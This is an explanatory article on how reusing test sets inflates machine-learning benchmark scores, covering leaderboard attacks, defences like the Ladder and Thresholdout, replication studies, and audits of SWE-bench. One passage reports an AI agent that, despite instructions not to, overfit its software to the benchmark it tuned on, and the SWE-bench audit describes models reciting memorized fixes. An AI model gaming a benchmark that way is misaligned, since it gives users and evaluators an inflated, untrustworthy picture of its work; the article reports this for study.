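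The Ladder's guarantee is weak at ordinary sizes. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 submissions, the best choice of η in Blum and Hardt's inequality gives a maximum error of about 16 points, which is more than the 10 points that the attack gains on an unprotected leaderboard. The attack's gain exceeds the Ladder's maximum error only from about 3,000 submissions. With 10,000 submissions, the attack gains 29 points, while the Ladder's maximum error is 17.

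The Ladder did much better than its guarantee when Blum and Hardt attacked it. They used a version that sets its own step size, requiring a new entry to beat the old best by more than the standard error of the difference. Its scores were off by no more than one would expect from the luckiest of k random guesses. Records soon become rare among random entries. The hundredth has only a 1% chance of beating the 99 before it, and a thousand entries produce only seven or eight records on average. An attacker who learns about so few entries can gain little by combining them in a vote.

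They also reran a real Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, with 1,785 submissions. The Ladder swapped a few neighbouring places in the top ten, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The original contest had shown little overfitting, so the rerun is evidence that the Ladder does no harm in such contests, but it can't show how much the Ladder would help where overfitting is severe.

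The Ladder can fail badly when a contest has data on only a few hundred patients, as medical contests often do. *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack that exploits the scores the Ladder does publish. The attacker submits one simple model for each available feature, such as the size of one brain region in a scan, and notes which submission last raised the best score. The feature in that submission must fit the hidden data fairly well, if only by chance. The attacker keeps it, tries adding each of the remaining features in turn, and again keeps the one that last raised the best score.

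They tried this on simulated data with 1,000 features, none related to the outcome, and a public leaderboard scored on about 40 cases. After ten rounds, the model's mean squared error on the Ladder was about 0.4, although a model with no predictive power should score about 1. Ten rounds take almost 10,000 submissions, so a daily submission limit would stop most attackers. The result doesn't contradict Blum and Hardt's theorem, which gives no useful guarantee with only 40 cases.

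Chaibub Neto and colleagues propose blurring the published score. Their server draws random samples from the test set, with repeats allowed, and reports the average score over those samples. If it draws too few samples, honest contestants can't tell whether they are improving. If it draws too many, the average is so close to the real score that the attack works again.

### The reusable holdout

Noise is also the main ingredient of the reusable holdout, an algorithm for a wider problem. A leaderboard only has to get the best score right, but a scientist may want an accurate answer to every question asked of a data set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues set out the method, which they call Thresholdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The analyst has a training set, and a server keeps a separate holdout set hidden. When the analyst submits a model, the server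 does the following:

1. Score the model on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, which the server shifts by a small random amount each time, return the training score.
3. If they differ by more, return the holdout score with random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

Returning the training score reveals almost nothing about the holdout set, since the analyst could have computed that score without the server. The server uses up its budget only when the analyst has overfitted to the training data and needs to know it.

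The noise hides small chance differences between scores but leaves large differences visible. In the example with 10,000 questions, the attacker sorted answer sheets using score differences of about half a point. If the server added noise with a standard deviation of 2 points to every score, many sheets would land on the wrong side of 50%, and the vote's score would fall from 60% to about 52.4%. A contestant with a real gain of ten points would still see it clearly.

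The formal guarantee rests on differential privacy, a property first developed to protect people's records. An algorithm has it if replacing any one example in the data would barely change the probability of each possible output. A model built from such outputs can't depend much on the quirks of particular test examples. As Feldman and colleagues summarise the results, noise reduces the worst-case inflation from the order of √(k/n) to roughly k^(1/4)/√n. For 1,000 questions and 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, it falls from 0.32 to 0.06. With noise, a data set can safely be used to answer about k² questions instead of k.

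Under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient algorithm can give accurate answers to many more than n² questions when each question may depend on earlier answers. This limit doesn't apply to the Ladder because it doesn't try to answer every question. Both defences also need a server that keeps the labels secret, so they can't protect a benchmark whose answers are on the internet. Feldman and colleagues noted in 2019 that most benchmarks and contests still used an ordinary test set without either defence.

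### Why practice may be milder than the worst case

Ordinary research doesn't inflate scores by anything close to the √(k/n) bound. If it did, the best-known benchmarks would have become worthless long ago. Roelofs and colleagues found little serious overfitting across more than a hundred Kaggle contests, and models that did better on ImageNet's old test set generally did better on new photographs too. Theorists have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be right.

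Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers behave as if they were using the Ladder. Someone who checks only whether a new method clearly beats the current best, and ignores all other scores, learns no more than they would from the Ladder. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a version of this idea on AI agents, language models that run machine learning experiments on their own. On eight data sets, they replaced the numerical score with a single bit indicating whether the agent's latest model had beaten its best so far. Agents with one-bit feedback did as well as agents with full scores, or slightly better. The agents seem to have had little need for the fine detail in full scores, which an attacker needs.

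The same experiments support a related explanation, that successful methods can be described briefly. Bertran and colleagues had one agent develop a good method with full feedback, then compressed its strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (word fragments). A fresh agent with the prompt and the training data, but no access to the validation scores, matched the first agent within 5% at 38 of 41 stages. A prompt that short can hold little information about the quirks of thousands of test examples. When the researchers instead gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the agents overfitted heavily, and fresh agents couldn't reproduce those gains from a short prompt. However, the language model may have seen some of these well-known data sets during its own training, so the prompt may not have been the fresh agent's only source of information about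 them.

The Ladder explanation is weaker for benchmarks that report many scores. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, consider leaderboards on which users can choose how to weight several tasks. Suppose three models have error rates on two tasks of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10%. Each model is the best for some choice of weights, so each counts as a record, and the leaderboard reveals information about all three. Allouah and Duchi proved that for a fixed number of tasks, the test set only has to grow like log k to stay reliable in the worst case. Once the number of tasks is a large enough multiple of log k, the test set has to grow like √k, just as it would if the server had to answer every question accurately.

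Allouah and Duchi then ran attacks on saved results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a random rule for sending some questions to one language model and the rest to another, and the final entry took a majority vote among the more successful rules. When the leaderboard revealed an entry's task scores only if no earlier entry had done at least as well on every task, the final entry came first on the reused questions in 95% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks, but never on held-out questions. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, the rate of false first places was 49%, ranging from under 1% to 76% depending on the benchmark. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often anything similar happens in ordinary development.

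Another explanation is that many benchmark questions have more than two possible answers. On a yes/no question, knowing that a guess is wrong reveals the right answer. With 1,000 classes, as on ImageNet, it rules out only one of them, and an attacker can't turn a low-scoring set of answers into a high-scoring one by reversing every answer. Feldman and colleagues proved that, for an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the labels, the number of submissions needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, a paper from the same year, then determined how much inflation is possible for any number of classes.

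A real attacker would start with a decent model, which removes much of this protection. If the right label is usually among the model's top two guesses, the attacker only has to choose between two answers. Feldman and colleagues tried this on ImageNet's 50,000 test images, and their best attack gained about 3 points with 5,000 submissions. The yes/no example above had the same ratio of submissions to examples, and the vote there gained 10 points. A deliberate attack by experts therefore gained less than a third of what that simple calculation suggests.

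Similarity between models also limits how much reusing a test set can inflate scores. If a thousand contestants submitted exact copies of one model, they would have only one chance to get lucky. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that a typical pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. The standard calculation allows about 257,000 models, all fixed in advance, before there is a 5% risk that some score is off by more than one point. Accounting for similarity roughly quadruples that number.

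Mania and colleagues get a far higher number, 100 million models, by also assuming that some images are easy for every model and that errors on the rest are independent. They acknowledge that real models don't quite fit this assumption, but think the mismatch probably makes the true number even higher. Even 100 million may not be enough once people use earlier scores to choose their next model. A test set of 50,000 images allows 50,001 possible scores, so if the next model depended on the exact values of two earlier scores, it could be any of 2.5 billion models. Similarity between models probably explains part of the gap between theory and practice, but the proven gain for real models is modest.

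### Ten thousand scores on a hundred puzzles

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. A program sees a few examples of grids before and after a change, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Four contests between 2020 and 2024 scored contestants on the same 100 private tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced the benchmark's next version, estimates that the organisers disclosed about 10,000 scores in that time, and warns that some of the progress on the leaderboard may have come from adaptation to those tasks.

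With k = 10,000 and n = 100, √(k/n) is 10, or 1,000 percentage points. No score can be off by more than 100 points, so the bound is uninformative. It is uninformative even for a single team that saw only 100 scores, because √(k/n) is then 1, or 100 points. Even if contestants had fixed all 10,000 programs before seeing any scores, the formula for picking the best of k methods would allow an inflation of up to 25 points.

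A bound this large means that theory can't guarantee the scores are accurate, but it doesn't show that they were inflated by 25 points, or at all. The bound describes how much a determined attacker could inflate scores on a test that suits the attack, and ARC suits it badly. A random answer to a yes/no question is right half the time, but a three-by-three grid in ten colours can be filled in a billion ways. Programs that guessed at random would nearly all score zero, so an attacker who submitted a thousand of them couldn't use the scores to tell which guesses were better. Many teams also build on one another's published programs, which makes their entries similar.

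Even honest work could have caused some inflation. Suppose a contestant adds a routine for completing symmetrical patterns and the score rises by three points. The contestant has learned that the hidden set of 100 tasks contains about three such puzzles, and may spend the next month on symmetry. The routine does solve those puzzles, but if symmetry is twice as common in the hidden set as in ARC puzzles generally, the score will overstate what the program can do.

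Measuring the inflation would require fresh tasks as difficult as the private ones. *ARC-AGI-2* reports that the existing public tasks were generally easier, so they aren't suitable, because a gap between public and private scores could reflect the difference in difficulty.

The organisers have since separated feedback from final scoring, using 120 tasks for the leaderboard during the contest and another 120 for the final result (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Contestants can't tune their programs to the final tasks because they get no scores on them during the contest, but a score of 25% on 120 tasks still has a margin of error of about ±8 points. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the contest, also plans to release a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. Between releases, it compares models' scores on the public tasks with their scores on the semi-private tasks, which it shows to AI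 companies' models but doesn't publish. If the gap narrows, it suspects that the semi-private tasks have leaked or that developers have overfitted to them. The gap would also narrow if models could solve nearly all the tasks in both sets.

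## Old models scored on new data

A determined attacker can inflate a score enormously, but researchers can't work out from mathematics alone how much ordinary research inflates scores. To measure this, they score finished models, unchanged, on examples that weren't used to develop them. If years of tuning against the old test set inflated the scores, the models should do worse on the new examples.

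### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Every Kaggle contest includes a small experiment of this kind, because contestants get feedback on the public part of the test set but not on the private part. Roelofs and colleagues analysed 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. They subtracted each submission's private score from its public score and averaged the differences within each contest. A large positive average would suggest overfitting to the public part.

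In all but five of the 34 contests scored on accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was within about two points of zero, and it was negative about as often as positive. Overfitting would do the most harm among the leaders, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top 10% of submissions separately. In a contest to predict what customers of the insurer Allstate would buy, the leaders' public scores were about one point higher than their private scores. That contest drew 24,532 submissions, scored on 59,657 public examples. On a yes/no test of that size, a majority vote of 24,532 random answer sheets would have gained about 20 points.

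A stricter statistical test showed more gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions. With test sets this large, though, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. The test also treated submissions as independent, although many were probably built with the same few software libraries. Some overfitting probably occurred, but its effect was usually less than a point.

The five exceptions had other problems. In a contest on recognising the surface a robot was driving over, the organisers confirmed that they had not split the test set purely at random. Another contest used brain recordings from only seven people, and Roelofs and colleagues found that the organisers had split the recordings by person. In the other three, at least one part of the test set had 209 examples or fewer. One had 90 public examples, so the margin of error for a model with 80% accuracy is about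 ±8 points. Averaging over a thousand submissions doesn't remove that error, because they are all scored on the same 90 examples and an easy set raises every score. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

Bönisch and Losaria (2025), in *Kaggle Chronicles*, found that scores across contests of all kinds typically moved by 5 to 10% of the range of public scores. Their measure ignores direction, so chance alone makes it positive. It also includes forecasting contests, where the private data come from a later period. In one, M5, contestants predicted 28 days of sales at Walmart. Sales had risen from May to June in each of the five previous years, and many teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05, which improved their public scores. The multiplier was overfitted to one period, and it did so much damage because the usual rise didn't come in June 2016.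 Some teams in the public top 100 fell far down the rankings, while others that had avoided the multiplier climbed by 1,000 to 5,000 places.

### Two image benchmarks rebuilt

Many research benchmarks have no private test data to check scores against. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, therefore built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. They took images from the original sources, chose ImageNet photographs from about the same period as the originals, and gave the people checking the labels the original instructions. They used the new test sets to score models from about a decade of research.

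Every model did worse on the new data, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. When allowed five guesses per image, it dropped from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. But the order of the models barely changed, and AlexNet ranked 64th on both the old and new ImageNet test sets.

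The drop in a model's score is the sum of three parts:

drop = (old score − true accuracy on the old kind of image)
  + (true accuracy on the old kind − true accuracy on the new kind)
  + (true accuracy on the new kind − new score)

The first part is mainly adaptive overfitting, the second is distribution shift, and the third is chance. With 10,000 new images, chance accounts for about one point at most.

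A drop in one model's score could come from overfitting or distribution shift, but comparing models can help distinguish them. Recht and colleagues found that each additional point on the old ImageNet test set went with 1.1 additional points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 with 1.7, so models with higher old scores dropped less. If researchers had spent years tuning to the old images without making real progress, new scores would have levelled off while old scores kept rising, and the latest models would have dropped the most.

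Those slopes might suggest that newer models cope better with unfamiliar images, but a simple model in the same paper offers a duller explanation. Suppose the images' difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each method has a skill s. If the method labels an image of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), its accuracy on the whole test set is

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

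Harder images mean a higher μ, which subtracts the same amount inside the outer brackets for every method. The order therefore can't change. But Φ flattens out near 100%, so a strong method loses fewer points than a weaker one. Subtracting 0.45 for every method comes very close to the CIFAR-10 results:

| Method | Old test set | New test set | Predicted by subtracting 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best neural network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
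| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 90.1% |
| VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 84.8% |
| Early neural network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| Random features (no deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 73.0% |

A uniform increase in difficulty is therefore enough to explain both the drops in score and the stable ranking, but this doesn't prove that it caused them. Recht and colleagues present the model only as an illustration. They also note that overfitting could have lowered every method's score by roughly the same amount, which would not show up in a comparison between methods.

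### Why the new images were harder

Recht and colleagues found further evidence for distribution shift when they changed how they chose the images. They had shown online workers grids of photographs and asked them to pick those that belonged to a given class, such as a breed of dog. From the same pool, they then made three ImageNet test sets, all with correct labels. On the set whose images workers had picked 93% of the time on average, models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test set. They scored 3 points lower on the set that averaged 85%, and 12 points lower on the set that averaged 73%. The choice of images thus changed accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and models of similar accuracy.

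The 73% set supplied the headline results because it seemed the closest match to the original images, which workers picked 71% of the time. Other researchers later found that the match was worse than it looked. With only about ten workers per image, an image that seven in ten picked may be one that only six in ten would normally pick. Many images in the pool fit their labels poorly, so the measured rates of the chosen images were more often too high than too low, and the new set was harder than intended. Correcting for this cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 3.6 (±1.5), which is all that remains to be explained by adaptive overfitting and other causes.

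People don't seem to find the new photographs harder. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar et al., 2020) found that humans were equally accurate on both test sets, while every model did worse on the new one. The drop therefore reveals a real weakness in the models, even if test reuse didn't cause it.

### One reading test, four kinds of text

A replication of SQuAD, a reading test from Stanford, separates test reuse from distribution shift more clearly. In SQuAD, a program gets a Wikipedia paragraph and a question, and picks out the words in the paragraph that answer the question. The usual metric, F1, gives partial credit when the program's answer overlaps with the right one. If the right answer is "baseball" and the program picks "baseball team", half of its words are correct and it has found all of the answer, so it gets 2 × (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 + 1), or 67%.

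In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, John Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) made four new test sets for SQuAD, using nearly the same procedure as the original. One used new Wikipedia paragraphs, to test for overfitting. The others used newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, to test for distribution shift. The researchers scored more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard and answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves.

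| Source of the new text | Average change for models | Change for humans | Gain on the new test per point gained on the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 points apart | – | 0.92 |
| *New York Times* | −3.8 | −0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | −14.0 | −2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon reviews | −17.4 | −3.0 | 1.36 |

After almost four years of competition, models' scores on new Wikipedia text were still close to their scores on the old test. Miller and colleagues see no evidence of overfitting, because new scores rose in a straight line with old ones instead of levelling off. The slope of 0.92 allows for slight overfitting, but even if overfitting caused the whole shortfall from 1, 92% of the measured progress would be real. The same models' scores fell more than ten times as far on Amazon reviews as on new Wikipedia articles.

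Miller's dissertation, *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2022), extends the comparison to more than 100,000 models and more than 60 kinds of distribution shift in images and text. In most cases, new scores still had a linear relationship with old ones, though the relationship was weaker for some shifts.

### When the winner's lead is noise

A ranking can stay mostly the same on new data even when the top model changes. The ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues tested ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy, and a shift of a few points can't reorder models that are far apart. The old leader fell to third and the fourth-placed model moved up to first, but both scored 72.2% after rounding. Choosing the old leader over the fourth-placed model would therefore have brought no measurable gain.

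Organisers can check for this by resampling, as Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021) did in *MS MARCO* for two search engine leaderboards. They drew 1,000 random samples from the test queries, with repeats allowed, and ranked the entries again on each. The leader in document search stayed first in 91% of the samples, and the leader in passage search, which looks for paragraphs instead of whole pages, in 73%. Neither ever fell below third, so their high places were not just luck.

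Medical-imaging contests often have too few patients to give such a clear answer. One asked contestants to predict a genetic feature of brain tumours from scans. With only about 310 samples, the entries scored little better than random guesses, according to Bönisch and Losaria. In 2022, Gaël Varoquaux and Veronika Cheplygina, who study machine learning for medical imaging, looked at eight such contests on Kaggle. In most of them, the winner's lead over an entry at the edge of the top 10% was smaller than the usual variation between public and private scores. A hospital that chose the cheapest or simplest entry in the top 10% would probably not have noticed a difference in accuracy.

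### New questions for language models

To check language models for contamination, researchers have written fresh questions in the style of old benchmarks. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In 2024, a team at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems of matching difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's wording tended to lose more.

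Slightly harder problems should have lowered the scores of similarly skilled models by about the same amount, as the harder images did, but the drops were uneven. When two models have similar old scores but only one drops, the more likely explanation is that its training data contained the old questions or close copies of them. This kind of inflation can change the order of models, which years of reusing the ImageNet test set hardly did.

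Annual mathematics contests give evaluators new questions that they don't have to write themselves. MathArena, a project that tests models on contest problems soon after their release, compared results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an exam for strong American school students. In 2025, it reported strong signs that models had been trained on the 2024 problems. Each edition is a fresh test only briefly, because its problems and solutions soon appear online.

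AI agents can also overfit without having seen the test in training, because they can keep adjusting a program for weeks. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, danluu describes leaving an agent for a month to build software for searching text by pattern, with instructions not to overfit but little supervision. The software was 1.4 times as fast as a leading rival on the benchmark the agent had tuned it on. On a second benchmark, which the agent hadn't used, it was 10 times slower, and some searches took too long to finish. Performance carried over somewhat better after danluu told the agent that a hidden benchmark would decide its score. This is one experiment, run deliberately without strong safeguards, but it shows that agents won't necessarily overfit as mildly as human contestants on Kaggle.

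### A sepsis model at another hospital

In medicine, scoring an old model on new data is called external validation. Researchers who didn't build the model test it on patients from somewhere else. One of the best-known cases concerns software from Epic Systems, whose electronic records many American hospitals use. The software estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

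Epic had reported an AUC, or area under the curve, of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, published results for Epic's sepsis prediction software on 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured an AUC of 0.63, which means that, given one stay with sepsis and one without, the software ranked them in the wrong order 37% of the time, compared with 17 to 24% by Epic's figures.

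An AUC depends only on the order of the risk scores, but a hospital has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. At the threshold the researchers examined, the software flagged 18% of hospital stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, less than twice the rate among all patients.

The test doesn't show how much of the gap came from different patients, different definitions of sepsis or an overly favourable original estimate. The researchers tested only one model, so they also couldn't compare drops across models as Recht and colleagues did. Even so, a hospital that relied on the developer's figure would have expected much better performance than the software delivered in Michigan.

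### What a stable ranking is worth

Hardt draws a positive lesson from the image replications. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls rankings, rather than scores, "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks. His strongest evidence is a dataset built to be as unlike ImageNet as possible while matching its size. *ImageNot* (2024) reports that the main neural network designs of the ImageNet era, trained from scratch on this noisy web data, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and that each improved on earlier designs by about the same amount.

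This is good evidence that ImageNet helped researchers find better methods, but those methods may not have helped with every practical task. Other researchers tried ImageNet models on six datasets collected for real applications, such as spotting leaf disease or identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras. On four of the six, network designs newer than VGG (2014) brought little or no progress. On those tasks, a gain of ten points on ImageNet went with a gain of less than half a point. So even when a ranking holds up on average, it may not justify replacing an old system with a new one.

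Hardt himself doubts that stable rankings will survive in the era of language models. A weaker model can outscore a stronger one if its developer trained it on material that resembles the test. He suggests training every model on the same practice material before comparing them. That wouldn't fix leaderboards that combine many different tasks, where adding a weak model can change the order of the strongest ones.

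Even a perfectly stable ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good enough. *ImageNot* warns against applying its findings about rankings to scores as measures of a model's capabilities. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, compares a benchmark to a compass, which can point researchers in the right direction without certifying that a system is ready for use. Koyejo cites interviews with practitioners, who generally used benchmarks to compare models, though those working on products and policy often found them inadequate for important decisions.

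Suppose five sepsis models each lost 0.15 of AUC at a new hospital. Their ranking would stay the same, but even the best model might miss most cases and send nurses to hundreds of patients without sepsis. The hospital could use the ranking to choose which model to try first. It would still need to test the models on its own patients to decide whether to use any of them.

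## Audits of language-model leaderboards

Auditors re-examine an existing test rather than collect new examples. They check whether its questions are fair and its answers are right, and how developers chose which scores to publish. The most detailed audits of language-model leaderboards concern SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes.

### How SWE-bench works

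SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 2,294 issues in 12 Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. An issue is a report of a fault in a program. Each one in the benchmark comes with the patch, or fix, that resolved it and the tests used to check that the patch works.

A model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It edits the code without seeing the tests, and a grading program then runs two sets of them:

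1. Tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, which check that the fault is gone.
2. Tests that passed both before and after, which check that the model hasn't broken anything else.

On SWE-bench, a model passes a task only if every test passes. Many of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a task. In August 2024 it published 500 of the better ones as SWE-bench Verified. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how scores on this benchmark came to appear regularly in launch announcements, sales presentations and companies' plans for adopting AI.

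The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrow part of programming. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of them in under an hour, and that nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. They also point out that a score depends heavily on the scaffold, the software that lets a model open files, edit them and run commands. Claude 3.7's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold.

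### The February 2026 audit

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that an older OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these the tests were too strict, in 26 the tests checked for things that the description had left out, and the other seven had miscellaneous faults.

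One overly strict test comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user filed an issue asking for pylint's diagrams of a program to show what type of data each part expects. The programmer who fixed this put some of the work into a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name, even though the name doesn't appear in the issue. A model's solution that draws the diagrams correctly but gives its function a different name fails with an error before the tests check any diagrams.

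A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, is underspecified. The task description mentions only that a function for solving equations in modular arithmetic misses one solution, x = 0. The human patch fixed that and two other problems, and the benchmark kept the tests for all three. Models often fixed the reported problem but failed the tests for the other two.

The audit also found contamination. One task was to fix Django's login code, which queried the database even when nobody had entered a username. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 the task's ID and an excerpt from its description, and asked it to recall the fix. The model named the right file and function and reproduced the new condition exactly, including a check for a missing password that the excerpt hadn't mentioned.

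To look for more cases, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the answers and 15 turns per task to draw details out of three models: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer. All three models could reproduce the fix or the exact wording of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini recited one task and its fix when given only an identification number. The published example for Claude is weaker evidence because Claude recited lines that the human patch had deleted. Those lines were in the public code before the fix, so any model taking the test would see them anyway.

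OpenAI gives examples of memorized tasks but no count, so the examples don't show how much contamination raised the scores. A model may also be able to recite a fix under questioning without using it during a test. The closest evidence on use is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. GPT-5.2 may have solved others among the 31 by guessing well.

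Strict tests increase the advantage of memorization. Suppose 80 of 500 tasks require a name that the description doesn't give, and two equally capable models each solve 350 of the other 420. If one model solves ten of the 80 by guessing the name and the other solves fifty because it has memorized the name, they would score 72% and 80%, and the eight-point gap would look like a difference in programming skill.

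### What the 59.4% applies to

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found 82 of them faulty, which is 59.4% of the audited tasks and 16.4% of the benchmark. The 59.4% rate can't be extended to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model kept failing, and unfair tasks are much more common among failures than among successes. The true share of faulty tasks could still be higher than 16.4%, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks in the same way.

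Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated that 5 to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were invalid, a lower figure than OpenAI's. They found 85 tasks that none of the five leading entries had solved, checked 40 of them by hand and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks implied that about 6% of the benchmark was invalid, and including tasks that only one or two entries had solved raised the estimate to 10%. They say they judged strictly, so it isn't obvious why OpenAI's reviewers found so many more faults. Comparing the verdicts task by task would probably explain the difference, but Ganhotra notes that OpenAI never published its labels for individual tasks.

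Auditing the tasks that models fail also finds mainly the faults that lower scores. If a test is so lenient that it accepts a half-finished patch, models will pass the task easily, and an auditor who studies only hard tasks will never look at it.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 larger tasks, whose human-written patches change an average of 107 lines across four files. Scale published 731 of the tasks and kept 858 similar ones secret to check for overfitting later. It built the other 276 from startups' private code, and publishes scores on them but not the tasks themselves.

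The design addressed both problems that OpenAI had found. To reduce contamination, Scale took its public tasks from projects with "copyleft" licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms. Scale expected AI companies to avoid training on such code for legal reasons. To make the tasks fair, people rewrote the descriptions, listed detailed requirements and, where it mattered, gave the names that the tests required. GPT-5, the best model at first, solved 23.3% of the public tasks.

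The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, carried out with help from Claude. The most common fault was tests that were too lenient. One task asked for a change to the forum software NodeBB that would let people register with an invitation and no email address. Both of its tests still supplied an email address, so they never checked the new feature. Another task came from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. Its tests would fail a correct solution because they treated 3 as present in a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4. The Flipt project had made that mistake itself and later corrected it, but the benchmark kept the early tests.

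OpenAI withdrew its advice on 8 July 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the public set). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public set is broken. The 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified isn't a share of that whole benchmark, so comparing the two percentages doesn't establish which benchmark is worse.

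The engineers labelled lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Most of the other faults cause good patches to fail.

| Fault | Usual effect on scores | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | Lowers them | pylint: the patch must use a name that the issue never gives |
| Underspecified task | Lowers them | SymPy: tests cover three issues, the description only one |
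| Test that requires a mistake | Lowers them | Flipt: the correct logic fails |
| Lenient test | Raises them | NodeBB: no test tries to register without an email address |
| Memorized fix | Raises them | Django: a model recites the patch |

Scoring errors in opposite directions may partly cancel in a model's total, but the total doesn't show which tasks the model actually solved. Two models with the same score may have solved quite different tasks.

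### How much of the rise was real

The best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved every sound task and nothing else would score about 70%, so at least ten points of the top score would have come from broken tasks.

Lenient tests can't account for all of that. The engineers labeled 65.9% of the tasks sound and 9.4% broken mainly by leniency, for a total of 75.3%. That leaves five points, or 3.6 by the agents' labels, from tasks whose main fault was a strict test or a bad description. Some of these passes may have been legitimate, since strict tests reject many correct patches but not all. Others may have come from memorized solutions. OpenAI's February probe had found some contamination in Pro too, though it was rarer and no model could reproduce a complete patch word for word.

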